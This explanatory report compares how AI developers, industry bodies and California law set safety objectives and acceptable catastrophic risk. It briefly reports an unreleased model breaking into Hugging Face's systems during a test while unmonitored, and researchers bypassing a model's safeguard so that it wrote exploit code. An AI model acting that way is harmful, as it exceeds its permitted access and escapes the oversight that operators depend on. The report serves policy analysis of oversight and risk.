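| Anthropic | Attacks with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Small teams not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as today's |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Meaningful help that lets a novice create a known threat | No deployment without strong safeguards |
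| Google DeepMind | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | Whatever the company determines is acceptable | Help for attackers with low to medium resources in set scenarios | Apply a mitigation plan |
| Meta | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills | No catastrophic scenario that the model uniquely enables, unless mitigated | Small groups can succeed at complex laboratory work | Stop development if mitigation fails |

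All four companies use largely the same proxy, which is how much the model helps people who could not easily make such a weapon without it. They differ more on the baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest of the four to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity. But the threshold gives no figure for either. The other three describe what the model can do and leave the likelihood of an attack to the company's analysis.

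The frameworks also differ on help for experts. Anthropic asks whether a model could help a team build a new weapon able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and would use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a known threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

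OpenAI's response to such a model is stricter on paper, because it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and advise governments on how to detect and respond to the threat. Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, which would probably require much stronger security against theft, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

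### How much risk the companies accept

The frameworks are vaguest about how much risk may remain after a developer adds the safeguards that a capability threshold requires. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it considers the scale and probability of harm, allows a safety margin and records why the remaining risk is acceptable. However, it gives no numerical limit when describing how it accepts risk.

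Reviewers can interpret words like "significantly" very differently. Suppose that without a new model, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by a small group is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure). One reviewer might think the model makes an attack significantly more likely only if it doubles that chance, and so accept an added risk of up to 10⁻³ a year. Another might object to a rise of 1%, and so accept only up to 10⁻⁵. Both could say they had applied Anthropic's recommendation, but even the stricter reviewer would allow 100 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

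Companies are more willing to use numbers for proxies. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

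These figures and xAI's benchmarks make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't limit the chance of a disaster.

In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft justifies its qualitative capability thresholds by saying they can be adapted to different models and contexts while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Anthropic gives more detailed reasons in the history of its policy. In 2024 it stopped committing to particular tests in advance because they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It also found that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. It now adds that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

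These reasons support flexible tests and safeguards, but they do not explain why the companies leave the accepted level of risk unstated.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that METR compared. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they gave a score on every criterion, with the supporting passages and suggestions for improvement.

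Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
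| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, the group with the lowest possible score, includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express it as a probability and a severity. They also checked whether a company had sought input from the public or regulators, and whether it had justified any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, in numbers or in words.

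Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier risks are still under development. That may explain why nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. Even without one, companies could describe in words the outcomes they would refuse to accept, but they rarely do.

They give two reasons for wanting an explicit risk tolerance. Without one, a company defines acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can hardly examine that definition. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when the company later relaxes its standards.

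Most companies also used loose wording about what happens after a breach, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. So some of the eight companies that METR counted as having conditions for halting development may still be free to continue when those conditions are met.

The scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that companies may not act as they write. All six worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight, and they based the criteria on an earlier paper by one of them, Campos, and others. A company that thinks numerical estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable to use would lose marks by design. But an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores,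 since a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors already do.

The ratings also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI published its governance framework and Google DeepMind added its Tracked Capability Levels. The 34% therefore applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

### From a threshold to a release

Two decisions from 2026 show how the thresholds work in practice. In February, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the policy then in force required a written case that identified the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

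Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish. It said so in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Confidently ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The extra report reduced how much depended on a doubtful classification, which Boeing's process for MCAS had failed to do.

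OpenAI took the opposite approach to a similar doubt in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra. The breach involved a different unreleased model, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

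OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring. The new system checks all the text a model processes or produces, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin also reports that on 18 August, after the first warning about Astra but before the final verdict, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

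OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to resist harmful requests and planned to release it first to a limited group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The company would also watch for signs that the model had broken through its safeguards.

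The threshold led OpenAI to delay work and add burdensome safeguards. But the framework required OpenAI to stop development only until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote that standard itself. In the account Business Standard carried, company officials warned that the new measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". They did not estimate how likely the safeguards were to fail or how much harm would follow.

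## Could an industry body or licensed private verifiers set the objectives?

Instead of leaving safety objectives to regulators or individual developers, companies could pay for a joint body that writes rules for all of them, an arrangement known as self-regulation. Alternatively, a government could set the standard and license private organisations to check whether developers meet it. American companies and politicians promoted versions of both in 2026, but most of these proposals didn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

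### A standards body paid for by the industry

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide. According to TechCentral, Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that followed no rules or protocol.

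The next month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable process in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, with most of its money from the industry and a board that includes independent technical experts. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds on them counts as "Frontier-class", and all other models are exempt.
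2. Developers share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body tests them for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the US.

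The benchmark thresholds only determine which models the body examines. The safety objective would be the pass mark, and Hassabis doesn't propose one. Whoever set that mark would decide how much risk the public bore from models that passed.

Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the American securities industry. FINRA writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel those who break them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, can amend the rules itself and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties.

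Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned a standards body without such a supervisor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. It was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Apparently nobody had confirmed a launch by late November.

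The companies had wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation"). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved.

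Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the new body would probably support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The planners had not agreed on whether it should also test models itself.

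The authority could affect how much risk companies accept by defining how commitments work. For example, it could give all its members one definition of "significantly more likely", the phrase in Anthropic's recommendation, or let each company interpret such wording for itself.

Even a precise definition might have little effect if members could ignore it. Stan notes that the reports did not set out the authority's enforcement powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls the outcome of voluntary compliance "only a suggestion, not a standard" in remarks quoted by TechCentral. He argues that international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

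### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for more government control in an essay of June 2026. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the essay, models above a certain level of training compute would need tests by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cybersecurity
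- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could accelerate the other three risks.

The government would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet "high standards of safety".

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agree on independent testing and on a body that can limit access to dangerous models. They differ mainly on who should have that authority. Under Amodei's plan, a federal agency would presumably decide how much risk is too much. Hassabis would give that decision to a board that includes industry members and is subject to federal oversight.

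The quoted passages do not specify how high the "high standards" should be. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have outside evaluators publish whether they agree with a developer's assessment of its risks. An evaluator might agree that a model has a 10⁻⁴ yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, but would have no basis for judging whether that chance is acceptable without a limit, which Amodei's agency would still have to choose.

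### Regulatory markets

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed regulatory markets, in which the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The regulators compete for developers' business and can lose their licences if they fail to achieve the outcomes.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares Hadfield and Clark's plan with a similar one from Fathom, a non-profit organisation. Fathom's plan is voluntary, and developers that take part get some protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise a developer, but Scholl points out that Fathom's verifiers could only drop a client, and would then lose its fees.

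In principle, this division of labour fits the arguments for public and private choice quite well, and it should work where the government can count the outcomes. For example, a government could set a limit on injuries per million miles for automated vehicles and withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients' cars kept exceeding it.

Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge verifiers by their results. A lenient verifier might certify ten models that each have a 10⁻³ chance per year of causing a mass-casualty event. If the risks are independent and constant, the chance that none of the models causes such an event in ten years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A strict verifier that allowed only a 10⁻⁷ chance per model per year would almost certainly have a clean record too, so after a decade the government probably couldn't tell the two apart by their results.

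The government would have to judge the verifiers by the quality of their tests, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get by licensing them.

### California's verification laws

California's SB 813 began as a version of licensed verification, but legislators repeatedly changed who would set the standards. In an early version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Each certifier would have needed a plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk", subject to minimum requirements from the attorney general. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators later removed that presumption.

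In another version, a state commission would have approved the private organisations, which would then have set the standards for each industry, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

By June 2026 the commission itself was to write the standards. Only two of its seven members would have represented businesses that develop or deploy AI. Its criteria would have covered whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, foreseeable misuse, and the severity and likelihood of harm. That would have given a public body a say in how much risk was acceptable, although a developer would not have been liable just for failing to meet the standards.

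The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 drops the commission. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". These must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

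AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Those standards don't specify how safe a model has to be.

Neither law appears to make anyone responsible for defining an acceptable outcome. The auditors will check whether models comply with state law, but for catastrophic risk that mostly means checking whether developers follow their own frameworks. In a voluntary assessment that goes further, the verifier's choice of metrics could in practice determine what counts as safe. The developer would still influence which metrics are used, because it could choose a verifier whose metrics suited it.

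California may yet set safety objectives itself. Newsom convened four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules, and released their recommendations on 18 November. Under the recommendations, the state rather than companies would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be mandatory throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

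CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license verifiers and could revoke those licences. This plan is much closer to regulatory markets than SB 813 is. But the governor's summary does not include a limit on risk, so legislators or an agency would still have to choose one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Newsom presented the 85-page plan as a template for federal rules. The plan needs new legislation even in California. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

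### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The National Law Review describes four layers of control to which the companies committed themselves:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
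- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as dangers to monitor, but has no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

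The auditor would therefore measure the company only against its own intentions. If a company designed a filter to stop half of all requests for help with nerve agents, and it did, the auditor could correctly report that the filter worked as intended. The auditor's task would not include judging whether stopping half was enough.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense. The Standards Authority might supply the missing objective, but Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not among the companies planning it.

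The table compares who would make each of the four choices. The entries for the Standards Authority reflect the press reports of September 2026.

| Design | Harms that count | Risk accepted | Proxy | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Body, with federal agencies | Body, through its pass mark | Body | No US release, once passing is mandatory |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided | Body sets benchmarks for which models to assess; the rest is undecided | Undecided |
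| Amodei's federal agency | Four areas that Amodei names | Agency, presumably | Agency and third-party testers | Government blocks or reverses the release |
| Regulatory markets | Government | Government | Private regulator | Private regulator can penalise the developer; government can revoke the regulator's licence |
| SB 813 as signed | Not settled | Not settled | Verifier, with state guidance | Not settled |
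| White House accord | Accord names some; company adds others | Company | Company | Company fixes the problem under board oversight |

### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency would not give the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way if developers choose and pay them.

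A government licence might not prevent this, since the rating agencies had official approval too. Scholl argues that an agency lost business immediately if it was strict, but was penalised for leniency only about a decade later, and never enough to threaten its survival. Accounting firms have also faced small penalties. Those that audited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

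Customers might not demand strict verifiers either. Building owners want good fire protection because their own buildings could burn down. But a company that buys access to an AI model would bear only a small part of the damage if someone else used the model to start a pandemic. It might even prefer a lightly tested model that arrived sooner and cost less.

The comparison with rating agencies is weaker where a government sets the standard. The agencies largely decided for themselves what their top grade meant, whereas a licensed verifier would have to apply the government's definition of "safe enough". Scholl predicts that verifiers would provide only the government's minimum. That would be acceptable if the minimum were strict and inspectors could catch verifiers that ignored it. The objection applies more strongly to SB 813 because it does not set a minimum level of safety.

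Another response is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. One of the California recommendations is that the state consider having officials assign evaluations. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. But officials could reward good work by giving more assignments to verifiers that found faults others had missed.

Changing who pays evaluators would help too. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool money to fund them, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Evaluators might still go easy on a developer to keep their access to its models.

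A single industry body would prevent this kind of shopping around, but developers could still threaten to leave or withhold money unless the law made membership compulsory.

### Incumbents writing rules for their rivals

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

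Safety rules can harm smaller competitors without singling them out. If required tests and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but 20% for one that earned $100 million. The larger company might welcome such a rule even if it did little for safety.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and put representatives of open-source developers on the board. But the exemption depends on the body's own benchmarks, so members could bring a rival under the rules by lowering the thresholds. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments, but could come under its standards once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that they would have little part in writing those standards.

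Cohere has an interest in the matter, though that doesn't make the charge wrong. Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework their lowest score, so the company might have to change more than its larger competitors.

Founders could also make the rules too lenient for themselves. They might demand expensive paperwork from everyone while setting the required safety level just below what their own latest models already achieve. Such rules would burden rivals without making the founders' models safer. TechCentral says Hassabis proposes a majority of independent board members, which would make this less likely if the companies could not choose or remove them.

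Public oversight might also protect the companies. Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Courts have exempted some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust law, partly because the SEC supervises it. Companies that agreed on a slowdown through an unsupervised body would have a weaker claim to an exemption.

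### Can these bodies keep up with the technology?

Speed is one of the main attractions of both designs. Hassabis wants the standards body to update its tests perhaps every three months at first, and to replace benchmarks that have become too easy. California gave its agency nearly 16 months just to take the first steps on verifiers.

As with regulators, speed is a better reason to delegate the tests than to delegate the accepted level of risk. Supervision also reduces this speed advantage, because quarterly updates might be difficult if a public authority had to approve each change, as the SEC does for most of FINRA's rules.

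An industry body that can change standards quickly could also loosen a pass mark shortly before an important release. One compromise would be to let it tighten standards immediately but require public approval before it relaxed them. The supervisor would then need to recognise a relaxation, which is easy when a numerical limit rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ but much harder when a new test replaces an old one. The supervisor could run both tests on the same models and check whether any that failed the old one passed the new one.

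## How should a reviewer judge the harms covered and the risk accepted?

A reviewer should check which harms an objective covers before judging how much risk it accepts, because an objective with a strict numerical limit can still protect few people if it leaves out most of the ways a system could harm them. The objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a useful test case. It requires the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below 10⁻⁷.

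### Which harms the objective covers

| Check | Question | Evidence to request | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of harm | Which severe harms does the objective leave out, and why? | Every harm the developer considered, with a reason for each exclusion | The objective counts only deaths, so it ignores an attack that shuts a country's banks for a month |
| People affected | Whose deaths and losses count? | The places and groups included in the risk estimate | The estimate covers one country, but people anywhere can use the model |
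| Time period | When must the harm occur to count? | The period assessed, and how long the slowest route to harm takes | A one-year limit misses a weapon that takes three years to build |
| Internal use | Does the objective apply before release? | The date staff first used the model, and what it could access | The developer assesses the model a week before release, after staff have used it for two months |
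| Causal routes | Which links between the model and the harm count? | The risk models and the list of foreseeable misuses | The developer counts attackers who use its own chatbot but not those who use another company's app built on the same model |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation. A developer may reasonably deal with discrimination under a separate policy, but it should tell the reviewer which one. It should also choose which harms to cover before choosing the tests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, because a model's test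 performance does not reveal them.

The area an objective covers also matters. American nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for the limit on individual risk, and within 50 miles for the limit on risk to the wider population. A model available over the internet has no such radius, so Koessler and colleagues think its objective may have to cover the whole world.

How strict a risk limit is depends on the period it covers. If a model is in service for five years, a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year allows a total risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ for the model's whole life would be five times as strict. To avoid missing slow attacks, a developer could count every attack that begins during the year, whenever the deaths occur.

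Developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report by the think tank IAPS. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so an objective that applied only from release would not have covered the breach. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve releases. The reviewer should ask who approved internal use and on what evidence.

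The hardest part of defining coverage is deciding which causal routes to harm count. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. They worry that this test alone would include a huge number of cases in which the model played only a small part. A developer could therefore count only the direct effects of developing, releasing or using a system. An attack by a malicious user would then count, but hardship among workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

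The but-for test can also exclude too much. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe has a similar gap, because if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would meet the test.

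A reviewer should also ask which misuses the developer considered and rejected as implausible. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and there is no standard way to record which products depend on which models. A developer that excludes harm caused through other companies' products should say who is responsible for preventing it.

### How the developer chose the level

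| Check | Question | Evidence to request | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Why this level rather than one ten times stricter? | The comparisons and calculations behind it, including any the developer rejected | The developer cites only the most lenient limit it could find |
| Gains and burdens | Who benefits, and who bears the risk? | Benefits and harms for each group | The developer treats its own revenue as the public's benefit |
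| Narrow categories | What do the limits for separate risks add up to? | A total across all categories | Four limits of 10⁻⁷ replace a single one, so the permitted total quadruples |
| Number of systems | What would the total be if every similar system used its full allowance? | The number of systems in use | Each of a company's five models passes, but nobody adds up their risks |
| Baseline | What is the developer comparing the risk with? | The baseline's date, and an estimate of the risk without AI | The developer compares each model only with the one before |

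Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to justify an accepted level of risk: looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

Comparisons with everyday risks, such as driving, are misleading for very large disasters. If an event that would kill everyone on Earth had a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷, it would add only 10⁻⁷ to each person's yearly risk of death. That is a tenth of the individual risk British regulators call broadly acceptable. By this measure, human extinction would look like a minor hazard. A reviewer should therefore reject a justification based on individual risk alone and ask for a separate limit on large accidents.

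Other industries have such limits, but the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues take the British and Swiss figures below from a 2020 survey by Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory.

| Limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Yearly probability | How an objective of 10⁻⁷ compares |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transporting dangerous substances: unacceptable | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 times stricter |
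| UK, transporting dangerous substances: acceptable | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times stricter |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable | 10⁻⁹ | 100 times more lenient |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable | 10⁻¹¹ | 10,000 times more lenient |

The objective comfortably meets the British limit, but it clearly fails the Swiss one and would also fail the Dutch nuclear limit of 10⁻⁹. A developer that cited only the British figures would be accurate but misleading. The developer should explain why its system is more like a lorry carrying chemicals than a Swiss tunnel, for example because it brings larger benefits. The reviewer should also check how much activity each limit covers, since a limit for one tunnel ought to be stricter than a limit for all the lorries in a country.

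The best comparison for an AI system's risk is the risk of an activity with similar benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, compared nuclear power with coal. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any industry's benefits are comparable to AI's, so they think developers and regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits directly.

Another problem is that the test case sets a single limit for all disasters above 1,000 deaths, so it would tolerate the same probability for an event that killed a million people. The Dutch rule (100 times stricter for 10 times the deaths) would turn 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 deaths into 10⁻¹³ for a million. Nobody could verify such a small probability for an AI system, but the developer could at least explain what extra evidence it requires before accepting a risk of the larger disaster.

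### Costs, benefits and who bears the risk

A developer that justifies its risk limit by the system's benefits should count only the benefits that would be lost through greater caution. If a model would bring the public $3 billion of benefits a year and a missing safeguard would take two months to build, waiting would cost about $500 million. The developer should weigh that sum, rather than the full $3 billion, against the harm the safeguard would prevent.

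A developer should also count benefits only once. Koessler and colleagues think it should consider them when it sets the risk limit. If it used them to justify a lenient limit, and again to excuse a model that exceeded that limit, it would in effect have no limit.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative is to test the decision against many plausible futures, as planners do for climate and disaster risks. The reviewer could ask which assumptions would change the decision. If a release is worthwhile only when the yearly chance of disaster is below 10⁻⁶, and credible estimates range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the reviewer can't tell from the calculation whether the release is worthwhile.

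Comparing total benefits with total harms can also obscure who bears the risk. A model might bring large benefits to its subscribers while exposing everyone else to a small risk of a pandemic. Even if the benefits exceeded the expected harm, non-subscribers would have little reason to accept that risk. The developer should therefore show the gains and risks separately for itself, its customers and everyone else. It could also consult the people who would bear most of the risk, and give the reviewer their objections along with its replies.

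Finally, the reviewer should check how the developer allows for errors in its estimates. Koessler and colleagues want a larger safety margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. If an estimate might be ten times too low, a model with an estimated risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸ could still exceed a limit of 10⁻⁷. The estimate would have to be below 10⁻⁸ to show that the model meets the limit. Stelling and colleagues also give a reason for a margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

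### Adding up categories and systems

A limit on one kind of risk should be stricter than a limit on all risks together. American rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶, each for a different hazard. These added up to 90 × 10⁻⁶, about the same as the single limit of 10⁻⁴ that replaced them. If the Federal Aviation Administration had instead allowed 10⁻⁴ for each hazard, it would have roughly tripled the permitted risk.

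An AI developer could make this mistake by applying the 10⁻⁷ limit separately to biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, which would allow a total of 4 × 10⁻⁷. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, the developer could allow 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each, or give a larger share to the risks that are most expensive to reduce. Without a check on the total, a developer could make any limit more lenient by dividing the risks into more categories.

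The same arithmetic applies to systems. If 50 systems each had a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷, the total would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though every developer had kept its promise. That total would be five times the British "acceptable" line, though well below the "unacceptable" one, and 5,000 times the Swiss "unacceptable" line.

This sum assumes that each system creates a separate risk. It would overstate the danger if the same few terrorists would pick just one of the 50 models, and understate it if they could combine several models to do something that none could do alone. A reviewer can ask one developer for the total across its own products, but only a regulator or an industry body is likely to have the information to add up the risks of all developers.

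Developers mostly judge each kind of risk separately in their frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to reach an overall verdict. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. Some industries let a reduction in one risk make up for an increase in another. A developer might argue, for example, that its model prevents more cyberattacks than it enables. The reviewer should be more doubtful if the developer uses this benefit to justify a higher risk of pandemics, because the people exposed to that risk may not be the ones protected from cyberattacks.

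### Marginal risk and its baselines

For some harms, a reviewer needs to know how much risk the model adds. Criminals carried out cyberattacks before language models existed, so it would be unreasonable to blame a new model for all of them. Loss of control over an AI system, however, is possible only if someone builds the system. Koessler and colleagues would therefore usually measure added risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, but would not need a baseline where AI creates a new one.

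The choice of baseline can determine a reviewer's verdict. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1 in 1,000 before modern AI, existing models have raised it to 2 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 2.1 in 1,000 (these figures are invented). The risk with the new model would be 5% higher than it is today, but more than double what it was before modern AI.

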